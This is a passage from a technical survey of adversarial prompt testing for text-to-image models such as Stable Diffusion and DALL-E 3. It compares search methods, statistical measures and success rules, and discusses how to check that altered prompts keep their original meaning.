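| DeepFloyd | greedy | 3.5% | 18.7% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 52.1% | 60.4% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 70.7% | 76.4% |

Part of SAGE's lead probably comes from its better set of classifiers, since the greedy search used only one. The 10% threshold is also low for the weaker models. For five objects Liu and colleagues picked out as fragile, such as umbrellas and basketballs, plain template prompts failed in 2.7% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% from version 1.5 and 50.5% from GLIDE. A prompt that fails more than 10% of the time is therefore a real finding for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but possibly not for GLIDE. The average failure rate of 67.5% is more convincing than the success rate, because it is far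 above any failure rate the plain prompts produced in the same model.

Many of the failures involve verbs. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually renders "A photo of a cat and fish" correctly, but 97% of its images for "A photo of a cat fighting fish" have no cat. The model seems to treat "fighting fish" as the name of a species. "A photo of a cat chasing dogs" fails in 66% of images, and changing "chasing" to "playing with" lowers this to 29%. "A cat drawing a flower" tends to produce a drawing of a cat and a flower. Other prompts fail on numbers, fractions, viewpoints or parts of objects, such as a cat's paw.

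By design, SAGE doesn't preserve the meaning of the original prompt. "A cat fighting fish" is a new request, so the images have to match that sentence rather than "A photo of a cat". This avoids the problem with many of ATM's replacements, where an image that correctly matched the altered prompt still counted as an error.

The choice of language model mainly affects how readable the prompts are. With LLaMA, 58.6% of searches found failures, and 56.3% found them with a prompt that the raters accepted as valid. When GPT-2 replaced LLaMA, the figures were 60.5% and 48.0%.

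Researchers have continued this work on newer models. *FailureAtlas* (2025) automates the search for failures on a larger scale. *FineGRAIN* (2025) uses 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure, drawn from an analysis of users' complaints. It tests models including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, and people label every image.

### When the victim is an image classifier

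A search through natural sentences can also target an image classifier instead of the text-to-image model. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses Midjourney to make pictures that a classifier will mislabel. The pictures must still show what the prompt asks for, because a picture without a horse can't test whether the classifier recognises one.

Their prompts follow a fixed sentence with slots for the number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle of an animal. The weather slot, for instance, offers eight words, including "sunny", "foggy" and "humid". A genetic search fills the slots:

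1. Start with 20 random prompts and generate images from each.
2. Score each prompt by the share of its images that the classifier mislabels, plus 0.1 times the images' CLIP similarity to a plain description such as "a photo of a cat".
3. Combine words from high-scoring prompts to make new ones, and occasionally swap in a random word.
4. Remove two words of the worst prompt from the list of allowed words, then repeat for up to eight generations.

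The similarity term is meant to keep the animal recognisable. Ten volunteers rated how clearly the images showed the animal, and the average was 8.1 out of 10 with the term and 3.3 without it. That is a surprisingly large effect for a weight of 0.1. If the classifier mislabels six of a prompt's eight images and the similarity is 0.25, the score is 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.775. One more mislabelled image would add 0.125, five times as much as the similarity term. The published weight may apply to a rescaled similarity, which could explain the large effect.

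The search worked well against ResNet-101, a standard classifier, on ten kinds of animal. The table shows the average share of images that the classifier mislabelled.

| Prompts | Mislabelled images |
|---|---|
| Plain, such as "generate an image of dog" | 4.1% |
| Random words in the slots | 36.5% |
| Systematic combinations of words | 37.6% |
| Genetic search | 84.7% |

Words such as "foggy", "humid", "stretching" and "wearing clothes" were common in the most successful prompts. Zhu and colleagues then searched Google for real photographs with the same features, such as a horse on a foggy day. The classifier mislabelled 42% of 50 photographs, compared with 14% for searches with random words, so the weakness also affects real photographs.

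These results suggest that a classifier can be an unreliable test of an image generator. If a prompt asks for a stretching cat in fog and the classifier finds no cat, the generator may still have drawn one correctly. A study that relies on a single classifier would wrongly count that image as a successful attack on the generator. SAGE uses extra classifiers and human raters to catch this error.

### Rewording by rule

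*MetaLogic* (Shen, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compares the images generated from pairs of logically equivalent prompts, rather than searching for harmful wording. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a method for checking software when nobody has the correct answers. For example, a program that computes sines should return the same value for x and π − x, so a tester can find errors without knowing either value.

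The prompts use five familiar objects: a cat, a dog, an apple, a banana and a cow. For each rule of logic, the table gives one example pair of prompts and the share of all pairs under that rule whose images were inconsistent. The shares combine results from FLUX.1-dev and DALL-E 3.

| Rule | First prompt | Second prompt | Misaligned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | There is a cat with either both a dog and an apple or both an apple and a dog | There is a cat with both a dog and an apple or a cat with both an apple and a dog | 86% |
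| Associative | There is both a cat and a dog, along with an apple | There is a cat, along with both a dog and an apple | 73% |
| De Morgan | It is not the case that there is no cat and no dog and no dog and no cat | There isn't no cat and no dog or there isn't no dog and no cat | 59% |
| Commutative | There is a cat and a dog | There is a dog and a cat | 54% |
| Complement | There is a cat and a dog | It is not the case that there is not a cat and a dog | 52% |

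Overall, 59% of pairs from FLUX.1-dev and 71% from DALL-E 3 were misaligned. A pair counts as misaligned if Florence-2, an object-detection model, finds different kinds or numbers of objects in the two images. For prompts that specify positions, a pair also counts as misaligned if the objects are in a different order from left to right or top to bottom. Shen and colleagues inspected samples of the flagged pairs and judged about 90% to be genuine mismatches. They don't report how many mismatches the detector missed.

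The comparison only tests consistency, so the pair passes if both images leave out the dog. If the images differ, at least one should be wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

A bigger problem is that the study has no same-prompt baseline. Two images from the same prompt can also differ in the number of cats, and Shen and colleagues do not report testing for this or controlling the seeds. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025), changing the seed produced a median squared difference in the compressed image about four times as large as changing one style word did.

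In the paper, only 21% of the pairs from FLUX.1-dev were misaligned when prompts joined objects with "and" and gave no positions, so random variation probably explains no more than that for simple prompts. Specifying positions raised the rate to 63% for vertical arrangements and 85% for horizontal ones. But harder prompts may also produce more varied images when nobody rewords them, so these increases don't isolate the effect of the wording.

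Some of the pairs are also flawed. The researchers tried to make every prompt allow only one correct picture, unlike "There is a cat or a dog", but the De Morgan pairs still allow more than one. Denying that there is "no cat and no dog" means only that there is at least one of the two, so a picture of either animal is correct. Some of the 59% may therefore be pairs in which the model made no mistake. The template for a separate set of counting prompts, at least as printed, pairs "a cat and two dogs" with "two cats and a dog", which are different requests.

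The most complicated prompts are also hard for people to follow. In about 8% of cases, the models wrote text into the picture, often part of the prompt itself. This happened mostly with long "or" prompts. The paper gives their misalignment rate as 62%, 65% and 75% in different places, compared with about 46% for "and" prompts. These rates reflect the clumsy wording as well as any weakness in logic. The 54% rate for commutative pairs is easier to interpret, because swapping "a cat" and "a dog" leaves the sentence just as simple.

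Unlike *MetaLogic*, *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) compares reorderings that keep a sentence's meaning with reorderings that change it. Its benchmark has 11,454 sets, each containing an original sentence and one reordering of each kind. For example, swapping the animals in "a cat and a dog" should leave the picture much the same, while swapping them in "a cat chasing a dog" should change it. If both kinds of reordering change a model's images equally, the model is not responding to the meaning.

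### Access, cost and what a failure means

The methods differ in what they need and in which part of the system a success counts against.

| Method | Access | Cost | Readability | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | CLIP's weights | 3,000 optimisation steps, with no images generated | mostly gibberish | CLIP places a meaningless string near a picture |
| SAGE | the generator's weights, a language model and classifiers | up to 1,000 gradient steps, then 100 images per prompt to check it | ordinary sentences | the generator gets a clear request wrong |
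| Genetic search | the generator's images and the classifier's labels | 127 queries on average to fool the classifier 70% of the time | a long but clear template | the classifier mislabels a recognisable object |
| *MetaLogic* | the generator's images and an object detector | two images per pair | from plain to barely readable | two images disagree, possibly by chance |

Without step 4, which removes weak words, the genetic search needed 201 queries instead of 127. Zhu and colleagues put the price of a DALL-E 3 image at $0.12, so step 4 would save about $9 per search even at one image per query.

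*MetaLogic* is the cheapest to run on a closed model, but the model may not receive the prompt as written. DALL-E 3 normally expands prompts before generating images, so Shen and colleagues begin each prompt with an instruction to add no detail. If the instruction sometimes fails, the two images in a pair may come from prompts that are no longer equivalent.

A tester who lacks a model's weights could run SAGE on an open model and try the resulting sentences on the closed one. The evidence that this works is mixed. The prompts that Zhu and colleagues optimised with Midjourney fooled the classifier in 93% of Midjourney's images, 73% of Stable Diffusion's and 63% of DALL-E 3's. But those prompts exploit a weakness in the classifier, which was the same for all three generators. Failures of the generator may be more specific to one model. Given "A cat fighting fish", Stable Diffusion 2.1 regularly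 draws a species of fish, but Liu and colleagues didn't see this mistake in version 1.5, GLIDE or DeepFloyd.

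## Measuring the effect and ruling out chance

Before blaming an altered prompt for a bad image, a tester has to rule out the seed.

The seed alone can greatly affect how well an image matches its prompt. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) compared seeds by how often Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced the right number of objects when asked for exactly four. On 120 images of new kinds of object, the best seed was right 38.3% of the time and the worst 17.5%. A tester who used the best seed for the clean prompt and the worst for the altered prompt could report a large effect even if the alteration had none.

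Differences between seeds mostly cancel out over many prompts. *VisualPrompter* (2025) repeated its tests of two models with five seeds, and the averages over more than a thousand prompts barely changed. A study's average can therefore be reliable even when its example images are weak evidence.

Matched seeds remove much of this variation. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) found that an object's position, size and depth depend largely on the seed and stay about the same when the wording changes slightly.

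Chance is a particular problem for searches that judge each prompt by a single image. *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2024) used a language model to reword prompts until the images matched the original prompts better. The best improvement was larger with one image per prompt than with four or ten, because single-image scores vary more. In the same way, a search for damaging prompts can select a prompt only because its one image happened to be poor.

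### Four measures

Studies of altered prompts mainly use four measures.

| Measure | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | how well each image fits the clean prompt | ignores changes to anything the prompt doesn't mention |
| Classifier label | whether the image shows the right object | counts the classifier's mistakes as the generator's |
| Distance between image sets | whether the two prompts give different images | doesn't show whether the new images are worse |
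| Human judgement | whether people think the image fits the prompt | slow, and raters disagree |

A measure should also be stable. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) proposes checking this by raising every colour value in an image by one step out of 255. Nobody could see the change, so the score should stay about the same.

Converting a score to a percentage can hide a large effect. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* defines robustness as

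(1 − |clean score − altered score| / clean score) × 100%

By this formula, FLUX-1.1-Pro's drop from 32.05 to 32.00 gives a robustness of 99.8%. The look-alike attack on LAION-COCO captions, which cut the score from 27.54 to 21.32, would give 77%. CLIP scores don't drop to zero even for unrelated images, so the percentage makes a badly damaged prompt look fairly robust. The formula also counts an improvement in the score as a loss of robustness.

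All four measures need a baseline from the clean prompt, because newer models also fail without an attack. Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, asked three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 to draw one white shape in a given quarter of a black picture. They scored the results with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. The best Stable Diffusion score was 0.96 for the shape but 0.41 for its position. Without a baseline, an attack meant to move the shape would often appear to succeed even if it had no effect.

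### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of images within each set with their similarity across the two sets. The 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the full formula:

MMD² = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the images from the clean prompt, x₁ to x_N are those from the altered prompt, and k is the similarity of two images. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao and colleagues use the cosine similarity between image vectors as k. They drop the first term during the search because it is the same for every altered prompt.

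Suppose each prompt produces two images, and each image's vector has only two numbers. The clean images are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the altered ones are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The average similarity within each set, counting each image's similarity to itself, is 0.9. The four similarities between the sets are 0.6, 0, 0.96 and 0.6, which average 0.54. So MMD² = 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.72.

With cosine similarity as the kernel, MMD² is the squared distance between the average vectors of the two sets, after scaling every vector to length 1. It therefore can't detect a change to the prompt that makes the images more varied but leaves their average vector the same.

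MMD² measures the distance between two sets of images, but it has no built-in threshold for what chance can produce. Even two sets from the same prompt will almost always be some distance apart. A tester can find a threshold by pooling all the images, splitting them at random into two sets many times, and recording the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

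### The t-test on CLIP scores

Gao and colleagues' other main objective reduces each image to one number, its CLIP score against the clean prompt c:

D = t({e(xᵢ, c)}, {e(yᵢ, c)})

The function e gives the score, and t is the statistic from a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the data. For two sets of N images, the usual form is

t = (m₀ − m₁) / √((s₀² + s₁²) / N)

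where m₀ and m₁ are the average scores for the clean and altered prompts, and s₀² and s₁² are their variances. The next table has invented scores for four seeds.

| Seed | Clean prompt | Altered prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | 29 | 26 | 3 |
| 4 | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| Average | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |

The result is t = 4 / √((0.67 + 2.67) / 4) = 4.4. With so few images, a value above about 2 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

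Because both prompts use the same seeds, the tester can also run a paired test on the four drops. This gives t = 4 / √(0.67 / 4) = 9.8, against a threshold of about 2.4. The paired test is more sensitive here because seeds that score well with one prompt also tend to score well with the other.

These thresholds don't apply to a prompt that a search selected for its high t. If the search tries many harmless typos, one of them will probably get a high t by chance. The tester has to generate new images from the selected prompt and test those.

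### Which objectives beat random edits

Gao and colleagues compared four objectives against random edits on 50 ChatGPT prompts and 50 SBU captions, usually with 15 images per prompt. Two of the objectives were MMD and the t-test. The other two, KL-1 and KL-2, were based on KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. KL-1 favors images that fit the altered prompt better than the clean one. KL-2 replaces the altered prompt in this comparison with a collection of common texts.

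When fewer than half the words were altered, MMD, KL-2 and the t-test clearly beat random edits. With typos and look-alikes, they lowered the CLIP score more than twice as fast as random edits or KL-1 did. KL-1 probably did worse because a misspelling changes the text vector of the altered prompt, so the search can reach a high KL-1 value without changing the pictures much.

MMD and the t-test did best overall on the ChatGPT prompts, and the t-test beat MMD on the SBU captions. The t-test has an advantage in this comparison because it searches for low CLIP scores, and the CLIP score is also the measure of success.

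The researchers also tried judging each candidate by a single image, using 20 texts from each collection. This search did less damage than the one that used sets of images.

The search used one version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, and the evaluation used another, ViT-L/14-336, to guard against the search exploiting the quirks of one scoring model. The first model might give an image a low score for some odd reason even if the image matches the prompt just as well. A second model is less likely to make the same mistake, but these two are closely related and differ mainly in the size of image they take, so they probably share many weaknesses. A different kind of model would be a stronger check.

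### How people scored the attacks

Gao and colleagues also asked three people to rate how well the images fitted the clean prompt. N₁ is the rating for the clean image and N₂ the rating for the altered one. The rule has three outcomes:

- If N₁ − N₂ is more than 1, the attack succeeded.
- If N₂ − N₁ is more than 1, the attack on that prompt is "meaningless" and the prompt leaves the denominator.
- Otherwise, the attack failed.

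Each rater's score is the number of successes divided by the number of remaining prompts. The published figures are averages of the three raters' scores and range from 70.09% to 86.16%. According to the paper's text, the score is never below 75%. This is true for the t-test attacks but not for the MMD attacks, whose three DiffusionDB results are all lower.

The success rate excludes prompts whose altered version gave a clearly *better* image. The attack failed on these prompts, so leaving them out raises the rate. If 75 of 100 attacks succeed, 15 make little difference and 10 improve the image, the reported rate is 75/90, or 83%, instead of 75%.

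The paper doesn't report how many prompts the raters excluded, but they must have excluded some. With 100 prompts and no exclusions, an average over three raters would end in .00, .33 or .67, and 22 of the 24 published figures don't. If the raters excluded one prompt in ten, the true range would be about 63% to 78%.

The excluded prompts would also be useful as a control. If an alteration had no effect, the altered image would be clearly better about as often as clearly worse, by chance. In the invented example, 75 successes against 10 improvements is strong evidence of an effect, while 30 against 25 would be very weak evidence. A study should therefore publish both counts.

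Small numbers of ratings can mislead. For *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), researchers collected 60 ratings for each of 13 real photographs and 13 Stable Diffusion images, then checked what smaller samples would have shown. With few ratings, the Stable Diffusion images sometimes appeared to fit their captions better than the real photographs did. The study recommends reporting both statistical significance and effect size.

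### How repeated tries inflate success

An attacker who can try many times needs only one failure. If a prompt fails in a share p of its images, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 100, this chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, even without an attack. The table gives the chance for other values.

| Images tried | Clean prompt fails 1% of the time | 5% | 20% |
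|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 89.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

This matters for ATM, the word-level attack by Du and colleagues, which tries 100 candidate prompts per class and generates one image from each. Each of the 1,000 classes can count only once towards the success rate. Du and colleagues don't explicitly say in their supplement that one mislabelled image in 100 is enough for a class to count as a success, but that is the most natural reading.

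On that reading, the headline figures are a poor measure of how often a typical candidate works. If all classes had the same failure rate, an 81.2% success rate on long prompts would require only 1.7% of the candidate images to fail, and the random method's 41.4% would require 0.5%.

The classifiers mislabelled 16% to 23% of images from clean short prompts. If these errors were spread evenly across classes, 100 tries would give at least one success in practically every class, yet random changes to short prompts succeeded in only 79.2% of classes. Either the errors are concentrated in certain classes, or the random method had fewer tries or a stricter rule for success. The results table has only a dash for clean prompts, so readers can't compare ATM with 100 unaltered tries.

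The search-length test is also hard to explain. Du and colleagues ran ATM on long prompts with three numbers of search steps:

| Search steps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 68.7% |
| 100 | 81.2% |
| 150 | 67.2% |

The last 50 steps lost 14 percentage points, although a longer search should help or at least do no harm. If each figure covers all 1,000 classes, the drop is too large to come from sampling error alone. A long search may settle on a few words, making the 100 candidates nearly identical and giving the attack fewer distinct chances to succeed. Repeating each search with different seeds would show whether the peak at 100 steps is real.

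A better method is to select a prompt first, then report how often it fails on new images. Liu and colleagues did this for SAGE, using 100 images per prompt.

### Estimating how often random errors matter

*ProTIP*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses random alterations instead of a search. It defines the robustness of a prompt x as

R(x) = Σ I(x′) · Pr(x′)

The sum covers altered prompts x′ whose CLIP text vectors are close enough to that of x. Pr(x′) is the probability of drawing that alteration at random, and I(x′) is 1 if the images have the same distribution as those from x and 0 if they don't. A robustness of 0.8 means 80% of random alterations leave the distribution of images unchanged.

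The alterations insert, delete, replace or swap letters, or imitate hitting a neighbouring key, in 10% or 20% of the words. For each altered prompt, *ProTIP* tests whether the CLIP scores have fallen. To save computation, it checks the results up to five times as the images are generated. The z-value in the table measures the fall in scores relative to chance variation.

| Check | Images so far, both prompts | Changed if z is above | Unchanged if z is below |
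|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2.18 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 47 | 2.14 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 71 | 2.11 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 95 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 118 | 2.07 | 2.07 |

A single test at the 5% level would use a threshold of 1.64. The thresholds here are higher because five checks are more likely than one to produce a false alarm by chance.

*ProTIP* then keeps drawing alterations until it can show that robustness meets a target, such as 0.8. After n alterations, the margin of error is

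ε = √([0.6 · log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + log(24/σ) / 1.8] / n)

where 1 − σ is the confidence level. The test passes as soon as the observed share of harmless alterations, minus ε, reaches the target. If this hasn't happened when the budget runs out, the test fails and reports its estimate. The formula allows for checking after every alteration, which an ordinary margin of error does not.

In one example with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the test passed after 78 alterations. This doesn't follow from the formula if the logarithms are natural, as the underlying theory requires. At n = 78 and 95% confidence, ε is 0.27, so even with no failures, the test would only show that robustness is at least 0.73. No confidence level would raise that bound to 0.8. Passing requires at least 146 alterations with no failures, or about 600 if one in ten fails. The paper's appendix treats the logarithms as base 10 when it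 takes derivatives, and the same mistake in the software would explain the early pass.

The guarantee also covers only the test's results, which can be wrong. The settings allow the test to miss 30% of cases in which the average score falls by half a standard deviation. A model whose images always shifted by that amount would still appear to have a robustness of 0.3. The test may also count up to 5% of harmless alterations as failures.

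The estimates themselves are still useful. The next table sums the average results for 36 prompts with 10% of the words altered, apparently out of 400 alterations per prompt.

| Model | Changed, by check 4 | Unchanged, by check 4 | Undecided until check 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 103 | 266 | 31 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 108 | 254 | 38 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 112 | 262 | 26 |

At least a quarter of the random alterations measurably lowered the CLIP scores, and the average prompt would miss the 0.8 target in all three models. Many of these changes may be hard to see, because a fall of 0.39 standard deviations is enough to count at the final check. Running a spelling corrector first generally improved robustness, and Autocorrect did better than the other two tools tested.

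### What a credible report must contain

A published attack should come with at least the following:

- the failure rate of the clean prompt, under the same success rule and with the same number of tries
- the same figures for random edits of similar size
- the number of images per prompt, and whether the seeds matched
- the number of candidates the search tried, and how often the selected prompt failed on new images
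- the exact success rule, including how many samples the researchers excluded and why
- a measure that the search did not use, preferably ratings from people who don't know which prompt produced which image
- a margin of error for each rate

With 100 images per prompt, the margin of error can be wide. If 5 images from the clean prompt fail, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If 12 images from the altered prompt fail, chance could still explain the difference, but 20 failures would be strong evidence that the alteration raised the failure rate.

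## Checking that the meaning stayed the same

An attack is valid only if someone who reads the altered prompt would still expect the original image. If the alteration changes the prompt's meaning, the model should produce a different picture. Matched seeds and fresh images can show that an altered prompt changes the picture, but not that the model made a mistake.

Few studies check whether an edited prompt still means the same thing. Most compare the images with the clean prompt, so a model that correctly follows a prompt whose meaning has changed scores as badly as one that fails because of a typo. Searches for adversarial prompts make the problem worse because they favor edits that change the image, and the surest way to change the image is to change the prompt's meaning.

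### Word swaps that ask for another picture

Gao and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried BertAttack and PWWS, two standard word-substitution attacks usually used against text classifiers. In an appendix to *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, they combine both attacks with their own t-test objective and list the results for three prompts.

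| Clean prompt | BertAttack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| A red ball on green grass under a blue sky | ball → field | ball → orchis |
| A white cat sleeping on a windowsill with a flower pot nearby | white → green | cat → guy |
| A wooden chair sitting in the sand at a beach | chair → camera | chair → chairwoman, sand → baroness |

All six altered prompts describe a different scene. BertAttack picks replacements that a language model predicts will fit the sentence, and "green" fits in front of "cat" about as well as "white" does. PWWS uses synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, but it can pick a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. "Guy" is a synonym for "cat" only in slang, and "chairwoman" for "chair" only when "chair" means the person running a meeting. "Baroness" presumably comes from the novelist George Sand, who was Baroness Dudevant.

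Gao and colleagues avoided word-level attacks because a less common synonym may have several meanings, and the model may draw the wrong one. A sentiment classifier can still work with an ambiguous word because it rates only the overall tone of a text, but an image generator has to draw whatever the word names. Gao and colleagues conclude that word replacements need stricter limits but don't propose any. They also give no success or error rates for their trial of standard attacks, so it shows that these attacks can change the request but not how often they do.

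### Misspelled keywords

Zhang and colleagues argue in their survey that Gao and colleagues' own attack has the same problem. The attack misspells the most important words in a prompt, such as "astronaut" and "horse", and Zhang and colleagues question whether the image should stay the same once those words have changed. They suggest making subtler errors in other words instead, such as typing a zero for the letter O or "helloo" for "hello".

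The objection seems too broad. The test should be whether a reader can still recover the intended word, wherever the error is. Most people would read "astronuat" as "astronaut", and they mistype nouns as well as prepositions. Leaving the keywords unchanged doesn't guarantee the same meaning either. Changing "a cat on a box" to "a cat in a box" alters one letter of a minor word, but the new prompt describes a different picture. The suggested errors aren't new, since Gao and colleagues' examples already include "0n" with a zero, and one of their typo operations repeats a letter.

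However, the survey is right that researchers need to check whether the meaning stayed the same. Gao and colleagues chose realistic errors to preserve it, but did not test whether they had. They had human raters compare the images from both the clean and the altered prompts with the original text, but did not ask them what the altered text meant to them.

This hardly matters for "skky", but nothing in the published search prevents it from changing "ball" to "bell". The raters would then have counted a correct picture of a bell as a successful attack. The human success rates of 70% to 86% may include some cases like this, but readers can't tell from the paper how many.

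### A bat and a ball

Adding words to a prompt can change what it asks for even when every original word is still there. Du and colleagues count adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" as an attack because the animal disappears, and they describe this kind of result as a departure from what the user intended. However, the new prompt probably asks for sports equipment.

They generated 100 images each from the original prompt, the bat-and-ball prompt and a prompt for a baseball bat. They then compared the images' CLIP vectors with the vector for the text "a photo of a bat". Pictures of the animal were closer to this text than pictures of baseball bats were. The images from the bat-and-ball prompt varied more and overlapped with both groups.

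This shows that the added words change the images, but not that the new images are wrong. If readers of the longer prompt expect sports equipment, the images that still show the animal are the doubtful ones.

Another of their examples is a better candidate for a real failure. Adding "and a traitor" to "a photo of a warthog" turned the animal into a military vehicle. "Warthog" is also a military nickname, but most readers would probably still expect an animal, now with a person beside it.

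ATM, Du and colleagues' attack, does have a constraint meant to preserve the meaning. It uses a measure called BERTScore, which matches the words of the two prompts:

S = Σᵢ wᵢ · maxⱼ (vᵢ · v′ⱼ)

Here vᵢ is a language model's vector for word i of the clean prompt, v′ⱼ is its vector for word j of the altered prompt, and the weight wᵢ is larger for rarer words. The formula finds the closest match in the altered prompt for each word of the clean prompt.

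This score can't detect a change of meaning caused by words added at the end of a prompt. The language model processes text from left to right, so the vectors for "a photo of a bat" stay the same when "and a ball" follows. Each word of the clean prompt can still match itself, and the added words only give it more candidates. The score therefore cannot fall, however much the addition changes the request.

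CLIP similarity has a different weakness as a test of meaning. *ProTIP*, for example, accepts an altered prompt only if its CLIP vector stays close to the original's. But if a typo that any person would understand moves the vector far away, the test discards the prompt. A strict threshold could therefore hide some of the encoder's worst mistakes.

### No new English words

A simple partial safeguard for character-level attacks is to reject any edit that creates a new English word. The rule comes from Chanakya, Harsha and Singh (2024), in *Robustness of Generative Adversarial CLIPs Against Single-Character Adversarial Attacks in Text-to-Image Generation*. They studied generative adversarial networks, image generators that differ from diffusion models but also depend on a text encoder.

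The rule is needed because many short English words differ by a single letter. Changing one letter turns "bear" into "beer", "bean", "pear" or "gear", all of which a model can draw. A longer word such as "astronaut" has few or no such neighbours, so a typo in it is much less likely to name another object.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the rule on captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs with written descriptions. They allowed two character edits per caption and attacked Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without the rule. The table shows the affected parts of five captions.

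| Clean caption | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| grizzly bear … grass | grizzly beer … brass | !rizzly bear … grads |
| stop sign … upside-down | shop sign … up!ide-down | scop sign … mountedaupside-down |
| Three teddy bears … together | Tree teddy beans … together | 8hree teddy bears … toge,ther |
| bananas sitting … a wooden table | bandanas sitting … aawooden table | bananas sitti-g … a woodenitable |
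| surf board … wave | smurf board … pave | smurf board … waze |

They picked these captions as examples of the problem and don't report how common it was. Their model also used a text encoder trained to tolerate small edits, which may have pushed the search towards real words. An ordinary encoder might be easier to fool with plain misspellings.

The rule only catches words in its dictionary, and "grads" and "smurf" got through because the word list, from the language toolkit NLTK, doesn't include them. The published algorithm also differs slightly from the rule. It accepts an edit only if the caption then contains fewer English words than before, and doesn't check whether any of them are new. This blocks "beer", because one word replaces another and the total stays the same. But it should let "a board" become "aboard", which turns two words into one new one.

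The rule also doesn't test whether the intended word is still recognisable. A "scop sign" might be a stop sign or a shop sign, and only the rest of the caption helps a reader decide. The rule would reject "a big burly grizzly beer", but some readers might well take it for a typo and expect a bear. Abad Rocamora and colleagues judged the altered captions themselves, while looking at the originals. The rule is a quick way to remove the obvious cases, but it can't replace asking people who haven't seen the original. It also doesn't suit word-level attacks, which usually put new English words into the prompt.

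### Where the 56.5% comes from

Abad Rocamora and colleagues focus on character-level attacks because word-level ones often change the meaning. They cite a finding that 56.5% of one method's attacks changed the meaning. The figure comes from a small human evaluation in *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which studied attacks on text classifiers rather than image generators.

TextGrad uses gradients to decide which words to replace and what to replace them with. As safeguards, it leaves function words alone, excludes antonyms, and picks the most fluent of its successful attacks. For the human evaluation, Hou and colleagues took 100 movie reviews that both TextGrad and an older attack, BAE-R, had altered successfully. Four annotators read the altered reviews in random order, without being told the correct labels, and marked each one as positive or negative. An attack counted as valid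 if the annotator's answer matched the label of the original review.

On average, 43.5% of TextGrad's attacks and 39.75% of BAE-R's were valid, which leaves 56.5% of TextGrad's invalid. Random guessing would have matched the original label half the time, so the altered reviews pointed to the wrong sentiment slightly more often than the right one. When a review pointed to the wrong sentiment, the classifier that the attack had supposedly fooled gave the same answer as the annotator.

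The annotators didn't label the unaltered reviews, so some of the mismatches may come from reviews that were already unclear. The test also covers only sentiment, which is a much looser standard than an image prompt needs. Changing "white cat" to "green cat" keeps the sentiment but changes the picture. The 56.5% is good evidence that fluent word replacements can mislead people as well as models, but it doesn't estimate how often they change the meaning of an image prompt, a share that would probably be higher for the same replacements.

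### Asking readers what they expect

Hou and colleagues' evaluation has a feature worth copying: the annotators judged the altered text without a correct answer to guide them. A similar test for image prompts could work as follows:

1. Mix the altered prompts with unaltered ones and shuffle them. No reader should see both versions of the same prompt.
2. Show each prompt to several readers, without any images, and ask them to describe the picture they would expect.
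3. Have someone who hasn't seen the images compare these descriptions with the clean prompt, checking the objects, their number, their properties and their positions.
4. Accept an altered prompt only if a share of readers fixed in advance, such as four out of five, still expect the original picture.
5. Judge the images from the accepted prompts against the clean prompt.

Asking readers what an altered prompt describes works better than asking whether it means the same as the original, because seeing "red ball" makes "rde blal" easy to decode. Asking the same question about unaltered prompts shows how often readers agree when nothing has been changed. If they already disagree about what "a photo of a bat" describes, that prompt is a poor starting point for an attack.

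The next table applies the test to six alterations. The expectations are guesses, since nobody has put these prompts to readers in this way.

| Clean prompt | Altered prompt | What a reader would probably expect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| red ball … blue sky | rde ball … blue skky | the original picture | valid: a missing ball is a failure |
| red ball … blue sky | read ball … blue SKY | a red ball, since "read ball" makes little sense | probably valid, but readers should decide |
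| A white cat sleeping on a windowsill | A green cat sleeping on a windowsill | a green cat | invalid: a green cat is correct |
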